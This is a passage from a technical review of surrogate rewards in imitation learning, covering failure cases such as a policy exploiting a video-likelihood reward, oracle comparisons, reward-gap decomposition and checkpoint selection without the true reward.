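| β from 0.01 to 1 | yes | surrogate | walker-run |
| No imitation during practice | only before practice | surrogate | several *dm_control* tasks |
| VIPER | no | surrogate and exploration bonus | several *dm_control* tasks |
| True reward | yes | true reward | cartpole-swingup, cheetah-run, quadruped-run |

With a small β, the policy on walker-run improved slowly. Larger values made learning faster, and training remained stable even at β = 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two terms don't interfere because the imitation term acts in the states of the demonstrations, while the surrogate acts in the states the agent reaches by itself.

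Removing the imitation term is roughly equivalent to making β extremely large, since the surrogate would then outweigh everything else. On the walker tasks, the surrogate helped at weights up to 1, but alone it did not reliably produce good behaviour. The walking robot still learned to some extent, but the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. VIPER, with its exploration bonus, was also unreliable.

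This doesn't contradict the original VIPER results, because Escontrela and colleagues used 50 demonstrations and a more elaborate video model. But the newer experiments suggest that a likelihood reward becomes fragile when demonstrations are scarce.

With the true reward in place of the surrogate, the learner performed well on all three of the tasks where it had struggled.

### The cart that leaves the picture

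On cartpole-swingup, the policy exploited the surrogate by driving the cart out of the camera's view, which left a static and therefore highly likely image. The imitation term did not prevent this, possibly for the same reason that the two terms coexist so well on walker-run, which is that they guide the policy in different states. The demonstrations contain no frames without the cart, so once it is gone, the imitation term has nothing to correct and only the surrogate guides the policy. This separation helps only when the surrogate is right about unfamiliar states, and is a weakness otherwise.

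The policy learned the task when the true reward replaced the surrogate, with the same camera, world model and imitation term. Those components were therefore good enough, and the surrogate was the main obstacle. The visible exploit also supports this conclusion.

The result of the β experiment on walker-run can't be carried over to the swing-up. The surrogate works on walker-run, so the experiment showed only that giving a good signal more weight helps. On the swing-up, a larger β might just move the cart out of view sooner. The most useful missing experiment is probably the swing-up with β = 0. The surrogate would be harmful if imitation and practice alone did better than the full method, and useless if they did just as badly.

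### The robot that stays on the ground

Another failure came from training the video model for too long. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of the same model for between 100 and 100,000 gradient steps. On expert recordings and on recordings of varied quality, surrogate and true returns correlated well up to about 1,000 steps, but less well after that.

The cause was that each expert video begins with a few frames of the robot lying on the ground after a reset. As the model overfits, it gives higher likelihoods to every frame in these videos, including the first few. Poor attempts, in which the robot mostly struggles near its starting position, then receive much higher rewards than they should.

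An invented example shows why this traps the learner. Suppose an overfitted model gives −0.5 per frame for lying down, −2 for the awkward movements of getting up, and −0.1 for running. An episode has 500 steps, and getting up takes 50.

| Behaviour | Lying frame scores −0.5 | Lying frame scores −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie still | −250 | −1,000 |
| Try to get up, then fall back | −325 | −1,000 |
| Get up and run | −145 | −145 |

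Running scores highest in both columns, but an untrained robot's first attempts will fail. Under the overfitted model, each failure scores 75 less than lying still. When lying still scores −2, a failed attempt scores no lower. The researchers describe this kind of trap as a sharp local maximum and credit the imitation term with helping the policy escape it.

Stopping the video model's training early, after 500 steps for *dm_control* and 1,000 for MetaWorld, avoided the problem. However, the evidence for these numbers is the correlation with the true reward, which a learner with only videos could not compute. A common alternative is to stop when the model's predictions get worse on expert videos it hasn't trained on. That might miss this error, because those videos would also begin with the robot on the ground. Somebody would have to notice those opening frames and cut them out, or collect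 poor attempts for comparison.

### What went wrong with the four-legged robot

The explanation for quadruped-run is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that action inference failed because the robot's four legs look alike when it starts on the ground, so an image does not reveal which command moves which leg. This is plausible, especially since *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* had already reported a gap between learning from images and learning from physical measurements. That paper suggested that small changes in the actions affect the pixel loss too irregularly for gradient methods to find the best actions.

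But the learner succeeded with the true reward while using the same images and imitation term, so poor action inference can't be enough to cause the failure. Perhaps the true reward was strong enough to overcome misleading imitation and the surrogate was not. Or the surrogate may have been the main problem, as it was for the cart.

Training with the expert's true actions and the surrogate reward would help separate these explanations. If the robot then ran, the surrogate would be adequate once imitation worked. If it still failed, the surrogate would be inadequate even without errors in the inferred actions.

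The substitution may also have changed the balance between the terms. The influence of V depends on β and on how much the reward differs between good and bad behaviour. Because of the compression, moving a frame from −1,000 to −500 nats raises the surrogate reward by only 0.69, whereas the true reward can differ by 1 at every step. If β stayed at 0.1, the true reward may have done better partly because it carried more weight.

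Every true-reward variant also included the imitation term, so the results do not show whether the true reward would have been sufficient alone. Three training runs per variant are also few for a learner whose results can depend strongly on the seed.

### A reward model that has only seen one number

A surrogate can be very crude and still be useful. Zhang and colleagues justified adding one by citing *MAHALO* (Li, Boots and Cheng, 2023), which studies learners that cannot practise. These learners have expert recordings without actions and a separate set of mixed-quality recordings with actions.

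One baseline in that paper infers the missing actions and trains on the expert recordings. Another gives every expert transition the same maximum reward, trains a network to predict that reward, and uses the network to label the mixed recordings. Both then use the same reinforcement learning algorithm. A network trained on only one reward value can fit its data perfectly by predicting that value everywhere, so there is little reason to expect it to predict lower rewards for bad behaviour.

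The third method in the table, MAHALO, starts from the same constant labels but keeps adjusting the reward during training. Among the rewards that fit the expert transitions, it searches for one under which the current policy compares badly with the recorded behaviour. The policy therefore can't rely on high rewards where the expert data provide no evidence. The first three rows show normalised scores, where 100 is expert level, and the rest show success rates.

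| Task | Inferred actions | Constant-label reward | MAHALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 46.0 | 97.5 | 104.7 |
| Walker2d | 61.1 | 77.2 | 88.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.9 | 36.0 | 61.2 |
| Reach | 13.0% | 62.6% | 65.0% |
| Push | 12.4% | 11.6% | 62.4% |
| Plate slide | 94.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Handle press | 96.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Button press | 93.6% | 100% | 100% |

The constant-label reward clearly won on the three locomotion tasks, but on the robot-arm tasks it lost three times out of five, twice by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues still summarise these results as a clear win for it.

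The amount of data may explain much of the difference. For locomotion, there were about 10,000 expert transitions and 3.4 million mixed ones. Labelling rewards let the policy learn from the large set, while labelling actions confined it to the small one. For the robot arm, there were 100 expert recordings and 300 mixed ones, so labelling rewards added much less data. This fits the argument that a surrogate helps by widening the range of states the policy can learn from. It also makes the success on Hopper poor evidence that the reward itself was good.

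### Learning from rewards that are plainly wrong

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on stored recordings, many of the agents with the reward set to zero, drawn at random, or multiplied by −1. In many cases the agents trained on these altered rewards still behaved well, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

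Algorithms that learn from stored data are usually *pessimistic*, which means that they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data don't show. Suppose the reward is −1 at every recorded step and γ is 0.99. Staying within the recorded behaviour forever is then worth −100. ATAC, one of the algorithms tested, allows value estimates as low as −200, so it can assign an even lower value to leaving the recorded behaviour. Pessimism therefore favours staying within the data whatever the reward, and this tendency is the "survival instinct" of the paper's title.

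Staying within the data is only useful if the data favour good behaviour. Formally, the agent approximately solves

maximise the return under the wrong reward, subject to never leaving the recorded states and actions

and the data have a *positive bias* if every near-solution to this problem also earns a high true return. Recordings of an optimal expert are the extreme case, since the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert. Recordings of poor behaviour can also have a positive bias, for example if they stop whenever something goes wrong. To remain in the data for a long time, the agent then has to avoid whatever ends a recording.

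The table shows how many steps the one-legged Hopper lasted before falling, out of a possible 1,000, when the researchers used ATAC.

| Source of the recordings | Cloning | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 93 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Partly trained policy | 541 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
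| Mixture of policies | 345 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |

The negated reward penalises the robot for staying upright and moving forward, yet the robot stayed up for almost the whole episode in two of the three cases. But the researchers had helped the wrong-reward agents by deleting the transitions in which the robot falls. Otherwise, an agent could fall and still remain within the data. For the random policy's recordings, this deletion alone raised the true-reward agent from 79 steps to 567. Deciding which transitions to delete takes some knowledge of the task, so the choice of data supplied some of the information that a reward normally provides. The researchers also used the true score to tune each algorithm separately for each wrong reward.

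The effect depends on the data, as the theory predicts. All HalfCheetah recordings are 1,000 steps long, so their length does not favour better behaviour, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. When the recordings came from a variety of policies, agents could stay within the data in many ways, and the true reward was generally better than the wrong ones. A wider range of recordings can therefore make the quality of the reward matter more.

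Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, and they turn the result into a measure of bias:

best return / (best return − lowest return under a zero, random or negated reward)

If the best return is 100, the measure is 5 when the worst of the three wrong rewards leads to a return of 80, and 1.25 when it leads to 20. The same control would be useful for surrogates. If an agent learns as well from a zero reward as from a surrogate, the experiment gives no evidence that the surrogate helped. The survival instinct might also explain why the four frame-matching rules that Dong and colleagues compared were almost equally good on stored data, although one of them failed completely when the agent practised.

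This protection largely disappears once an agent practises, because exploration takes it beyond the original recordings. AIME-NoB does not use pessimism to discourage this, and it adds every new episode to its data. After the cart has left the picture once, the data include the empty scene, and the surrogate gives it a high score.

### World models without a reward model

Another response is to do without a separate reward model. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2024) introduced IQ-MPC, which CDRED outperformed in transfer to real robots. Its world model predicts how a compressed representation of the state changes after each action. A critic takes the place of a reward network and learns Q(s, a), the long-term value of taking action a in state s.

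A reward is nevertheless still present. For a given policy, each Q function corresponds to exactly one reward function, and the program can calculate it:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

where the value of a state is the average of Q over the policy's actions plus a bonus for randomness. If Q is 10, γ is 0.99 and the next state is worth 9, the reward is 1.09. IQ-MPC uses these decoded rewards to compare sequences of actions when it plans. "Reward-free" means that the method needs neither reward labels nor a reward network.

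The training objective also resembles that of a discriminator. The critic minimises

−(average r on the expert's steps) + (1 − γ) × (value of the starting state) + (average r²) / 4α

The middle term is the policy's own average reward per step, including the bonus for randomness. Minimising the whole expression raises the decoded reward on the expert's steps and lowers it on the policy's. The last term keeps the rewards from growing without limit, with a strength set by α. Li and colleagues found that in some tasks the critic separated expert from agent so well that the policy could not learn properly, a familiar problem, so they added a gradient penalty to weaken the critic.

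Removing the reward network leaves one less model to train, and Li and colleagues report stable, expert-level results on tasks with complex movements and many inputs. The decoded reward can still be misspecified and rank policies wrongly, just as a separate one can. But since the program can calculate the decoded reward, researchers can compare it with the true reward in a simulator, and Li and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two.

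IQ-MPC also needs demonstrations that include the expert's actions, because the first term of its objective evaluates Q(s, a) at the action the expert took, which a video does not show. To learn from videos alone, it would have to infer the actions, as AIME does, or replace Q(s, a) with a function of successive states.

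## What a comparison with the true reward measures

Papers on surrogate rewards often include a comparison agent labelled "oracle" or "upper bound", and readers judge the surrogate by how close it comes to that agent's performance. These labels cover several kinds of comparison. Most change more than the reward, and some do not set an upper limit.

### Four kinds of oracle

| Comparator | What stays the same | What changes |
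|---|---|---|
| The expert's return | The task and its scoring | Possibly everything else |
| The same learner on the true reward | Algorithm, inputs and amount of practice | The reward |
| A learner with privileged state information, such as exact positions instead of images | The task, and sometimes the algorithm | The inputs, and usually the reward |
| A learner on a sparse success signal | Algorithm, inputs and practice, if the researchers match them | The reward, and how often it gives any guidance |

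The expert is not always a learned policy. For VIPER's robot-arm tasks in RLBench, Escontrela and colleagues recorded a motion planner that had access to the full state. "The expert's return" can also mean either the expert's average return or the return of the recorded demonstrations. These differ on Atari, where the researchers kept the best 100 of 1,000 episodes as demonstrations, so the recordings score higher than the expert does on average.

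One agent can fill several of these roles. In VIPER's *dm_control* experiments, the "Task Oracle" trained on the true reward with full state information and also supplied the expert videos. It was therefore both the expert and a privileged learner, but it was not the same learner as VIPER, which saw only images.

### Splitting the shortfall

Training the same learner on the true reward makes it possible to divide the surrogate learner's shortfall into two parts:

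J(expert) − J(surrogate learner) = [J(expert) − J(true-reward learner)] + [J(true-reward learner) − J(surrogate learner)]

The first bracket is the *learning gap*, which covers anything that keeps this learner from matching the expert even with the true reward, such as too little practice or a poor camera angle. The second bracket is the *reward gap*, the only part that can be attributed to the surrogate.

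Suppose the expert scores 900, the true-reward learner 850 and the surrogate learner 400. The total shortfall of 500 consists of a learning gap of 50 and a reward gap of 450, so a better reward could help a lot. If the true-reward learner had scored 450, the total would still be 500, but the surrogate would account for 50 of it. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only the expert's 900 and the surrogate learner's 400.

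Detecting a small reward gap also takes many training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 100, and each average comes from three runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 82. A gap of 450 is then clear, but a gap of 50 could easily be chance.

Park and Yang's regret bound splits in a similar way. If the learner has the true reward, the bound includes only a term for errors in the world model's dynamics. Learning the reward adds a term for reward error. With C at 1, γ at 0.99, a dynamics error of 0.001 and a reward error of 0.01, the bound is 20 with the true reward and 22 with the learned one. Both are worst cases, so the difference of 2 is not an estimate of the actual reward gap.

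### When the ceiling is not a ceiling

The reward gap can be negative. If the expert scores 900, the true-reward learner 250 and the surrogate learner 400, the learning gap is 650 and the reward gap is −150.

The best policy for the true reward earns the highest possible true return, but a learner with limited practice may never find it, especially if the reward is sparse. If random behaviour completes a task once in 10,000 episodes, a learner with 1,000 episodes has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success. Until it does, every episode earns the same reward of 0. A surrogate that rewards partial progress can lead the learner to the goal much sooner, even if it ranks some policies wrongly.

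VIPER's results show how much the form of the true reward matters. Escontrela and colleagues did three training runs per task and present the scores as graphs, which are precise enough to rank the scores but not to measure the exact gaps between them.

| Tasks | Task Oracle's reward | VIPER compared with the Task Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 15 *dm_control* tasks | Frequent, with full state information | Slightly lower |
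| 7 Atari games | The game's own sparse score | Close |
| 6 RLBench tasks | Very sparse, after long sequences of actions | Higher |

On the *dm_control* tasks, part of the oracle's small advantage may come from reading exact positions and speeds. Training an agent on the true reward with image inputs would separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the reward. If exact measurements help, or at least do no harm, the performance lost by using VIPER's reward is no larger than the small difference in the graphs, which is good evidence for the surrogate on those tasks.

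The RLBench result is harder to interpret. Escontrela and colleagues attribute it to the sparse reward, which is plausible, but VIPER's reward also contained information from 100 successful demonstrations per task. Beating an agent that has to discover success by itself shows that the demonstrations were useful, but not that likelihood under a video model is a particularly good way to use them.

### What counts as the true reward

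Many robot benchmarks have two rewards that could be called true. In MetaWorld, researchers judge a policy by its success rate, but the environment also provides a dense reward, a hand-written formula that gives guidance at every step. The dense reward is itself a stand-in for success, so the performance of an agent trained on it is not an upper limit for agents trained on a learned reward.

TimeRewarder did better than MetaWorld's dense reward on 9 of 10 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the same algorithm, DrQ-v2, for every reinforcement learning method and ran each task with eight random seeds. They attribute the result to the hand-written reward formulas often giving little guidance before the robot touches the object, while the videos show how to approach it.

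However, the agent's reward also included the bonus for true success:

r = predicted progress + α × success

where success is 1 or 0. The program set α to ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 episodes, so a single success was worth as much as ten of the best steps. The performance was not sensitive to α on the three tasks where the researchers varied it. It is less clear whether the agent trained on the dense reward received the same bonus. The comparison also lacks an agent trained on the success bonus alone, which would show how much the progress reward added. The other surrogates did receive the bonus, and most did worse, so the choice of surrogate evidently mattered.

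An appendix reports that, without the bonus, "no successes are achieved" within 200,000 frames, although the agent completed parts of the tasks. It is unclear from the wording whether this applies to every method or only to BCO, an action-guessing method introduced in the same passage. If it applies to TimeRewarder, the near-perfect results depended on the true success signal. A further test on pushing a cube in ManiSkill suggests that TimeRewarder can do well without that signal. Liu and colleagues describe the policies in that test as trained purely on the learned rewards and report strong performance for TimeRewarder.

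*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction …* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its surrogate, Motion Prediction Reward (MPR), is learned from first-person videos recorded by people. A network predicts how tracked points on the relevant object, such as a microwave door, will move by the next frame. The reward is higher when the points move in the predicted direction. A robot that misses the handle and pulls back earns nothing for the motion, because the door stays still.

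All the agents started from the same cloned policy, which had learned from 20 simulated demonstrations with actions, and they kept those demonstrations for further training. They therefore differed only in their reward, although the use of actions means that this isn't strictly imitation from observation. Verghese and Atkeson compared MPR with these alternatives:

- a sparse signal of 1 for success and 0 otherwise;
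- a hand-written dense reward that reads the exact positions and angles of objects;
- VIP, which rewards getting closer to an image of the goal;
- RoboReward, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that watches the whole attempt and rates it from 1 to 5.

In a simulated microwave-opening task, MPR performed similarly to the dense reward and clearly better than VIP. RoboReward did better than the sparse reward but worse than every reward that gave feedback at each step. With the same learner and task, the reward gap for MPR was therefore close to zero when the dense reward was used as the true reward and negative when the sparse reward was used. In a cabinet-opening task, MPR, VIP and the dense reward performed about equally well.

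The real-robot experiments included no learner trained on the true reward, so the only reference points are the cloned policy and VIP. The table gives success rates after 100 practice episodes, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no practice | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| VIP | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| MPR | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

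These figures show that MPR improved the policy and VIP made it worse. They don't show how much of MPR's remaining shortfall is due to the reward, since 100 episodes may be too few for any reward to produce a reliable policy.

### When the training environment changes too

Policies trained in a world model raise another difficulty, because the comparison agent usually practises in the real simulator. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, tested seven world models as practice grounds for a pretrained robot policy. The policy first learned from 1,000 planner-generated demonstrations with actions, then practised in each world model on each of three learned rewards:

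- a small network that the researchers trained on simulator recordings;
- a vision-language model with no training on the tasks;
- a measure of visual similarity to an image of the goal.

The update rule compared attempts in groups of four, using only how many standard deviations each score was above or below the group's average. Differences in scale between the rewards therefore had little influence on the updates. The table gives success rates in the simulator.

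| Training | Click bell | Adjust bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 43.75% | 55.08% |
| Best world model and learned reward | 75.00% | 70.70% |
| Simulator with its own reward | 87.30% | 78.90% |

Jin and colleagues warn against attributing the differences of 12.3 and 8.2 points in the last two rows to the learned reward alone, because their simulator baseline changes the training dynamics as well as the reward. They couldn't simply add the simulator's reward to the world models, since it depends on exact object positions that a generated video does not contain.

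The opposite substitution, training a policy in the simulator on the learned reward, looks feasible because the small network and the similarity measure both score single images and so could score the simulator's frames. If such a policy succeeded at clicking the bell 80 per cent of the time, the reward would account for 7.3 of the 12.3 points and the world model for the other 5.

The existing results compare the learned rewards fairly with one another, because the world model stays fixed. Changing only the reward moved the success rate by up to 13.3 points for the bell and 5.8 for the bottle. Changing only the world model, with the small network as the reward, moved it by up to 22.5 and 14.5 points. This is consistent with Park and Yang's conclusion that accurate dynamics matter more than an accurate reward. But each of the 42 combinations had only one training run, and comparing seven models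 tends to produce a wider range than comparing three rewards.

### Choosing with the reward the learner isn't supposed to have

Even a well-matched comparison can hide a bad surrogate if researchers use the true reward to decide which version of the policy to report. Training normally produces a series of saved policies, or checkpoints. Suppose the expert scores 900, the true-reward learner 850, and the surrogate learner's checkpoints look like this:

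| Checkpoint | Surrogate return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 550 | 600 |
| 3 | 700 | 850 |
| 4 | 800 | 500 |
| 5 | 860 | 100 |

After checkpoint 3, the policy exploits the surrogate. A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the best true return reports a return of 850 and a reward gap of zero. A user without the true reward would probably take the last checkpoint, which has the highest surrogate return, and get a true return of 100. Picking one of five checkpoints takes very little information compared with a reward at every step, but here it raises the true return by 750.

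Jin and colleagues chose checkpoints by their success in the simulator. They say so openly and describe the scores as the most improvement each learned environment could support within the training budget. The scores are a reasonable measure of a world model's potential, but they don't measure the performance someone would get by choosing checkpoints without the simulator's success test.

Verghese and Atkeson's simulation graphs show the best checkpoint so far at each point in training, so the curves can't fall, while their robot results use the final checkpoint. On the real microwave task, VIP's success rate sometimes rose during training and then dropped, which a graph of the best checkpoint so far would have hidden.

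Choosing the best of several noisy results also inflates the score. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time throughout training, and researchers test six checkpoints with 20 attempts each. The best of the six results will average about 64 per cent. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new attempts removes this inflation. It doesn't remove the advantage in the checkpoint table, because the third policy there really is better and researchers can identify it only by using the true reward.

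Information about the true reward can also leak in before training begins. Researchers may try several values for the weight of an exploration bonus, the frame rate or the length of a video model's training, and keep the one with the highest true return. For example, the case for stopping the training of AIME-NoB's video model early rested on the model's correlation with the true reward. Watching the robot can have a similar effect. Verghese and Atkeson noticed in testing that the robot kept moving objects around instead of finishing, a case of survival bias, and subtracted 1 from the reward at every step to discourage this. Someone without access to a numerical reward could have made the same correction, but only after seeing the behaviour and recognising it as a failure.

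A fair test would select a checkpoint using a rule that is fixed in advance and relies only on information the learner's user would have. Also reporting the best checkpoint's true return would show how much using this rule reduces performance.

### Choosing a policy without the true reward

Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, propose such a rule. Their method, SOIL-TDM, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's sequences of states and the expert's, and selects the policy with the lowest estimate. FORM, which also compares the two sets of transitions, fits a separate model to the agent's. SOIL-TDM instead calculates the probability of the agent's transitions from its policy:

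p_agent(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) / π′(a | s′, s)

Here p(s′ | s, a) gives the environment's transition probabilities, π(a | s) is the policy, and π′(a | s′, s) is the probability that action a caused the observed transition. Suppose an agent goes left 80 per cent of the time, using two interchangeable left pushes with a probability of 0.4 each. When the agent goes left, each push is the cause with probability 0.5, so the formula gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, the correct probability of the transition.

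The divergence is the sum over all steps of the average value of ln p_agent(s′ | s) − ln p_expert(s′ | s). If the expert goes left half the time, this step contributes

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

The contribution falls to 0 when the agent also goes left half the time. In practice, three neural networks estimate the environment's transitions, the probable causes and the expert's transitions, and none of them needs the expert's actions or the true reward.

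Boborzi and colleagues tested the rule on five simulated walking and running bodies, using physical measurements instead of images as input. They compared it with FORM and two adversarial methods, OPOLO and f-IRL, each with a selection rule based on its own loss, reward or divergence estimate. When they selected policies without the true reward, SOIL-TDM matched or beat the others in every setting except Humanoid with two or four expert recordings and Walker2D with two. The adversarial methods' results varied widely under their own selection rules. FORM's results were more stable but generally lower with only one or two recordings. When they selected every method's policy by the true reward, SOIL-TDM was still competitive, so its advantage did not come entirely from better selection.

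Boborzi and colleagues write that the estimate "correlates well with the true environment reward". They support this with training curves for runs with four expert recordings but give no correlation coefficient. The curves are weaker evidence than the selection results, because any two quantities that improve during training will correlate. A selection rule also has to distinguish good checkpoints from slightly better ones and detect a late decline.

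The estimate is also unreliable as an absolute measure. Small errors in large log-probabilities add up over an episode, so the estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a real divergence. An error of 0.1 per step shifts the total by 50 over 500 steps. If the error is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies doesn't change, but policies that visit different states may well have different errors.

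A user can check part of the estimate without the true reward by testing the expert model on expert recordings that it was not trained on. Boborzi and colleagues did this with 20 recordings. For HalfCheetah with a single training recording, the average log-likelihood was 45.5 when they added gradually decreasing noise to the training data and minus infinity when they added none, so the test was enough to reveal the second model's failure. But this check covers only states that experts visit, and the policy is trained to lower the same divergence estimate that the selection rule uses. A policy that exploits an error in the expert model in other states would therefore also score well under the selection rule.

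The researchers used the rule only to choose between checkpoints and chose the method's other settings themselves. They set the discount factor to 0.7 for HalfCheetah and Walker2D and 0.9 for the other three bodies. Someone applying the method to a new task would have to choose the discount factor without seeing the true return.
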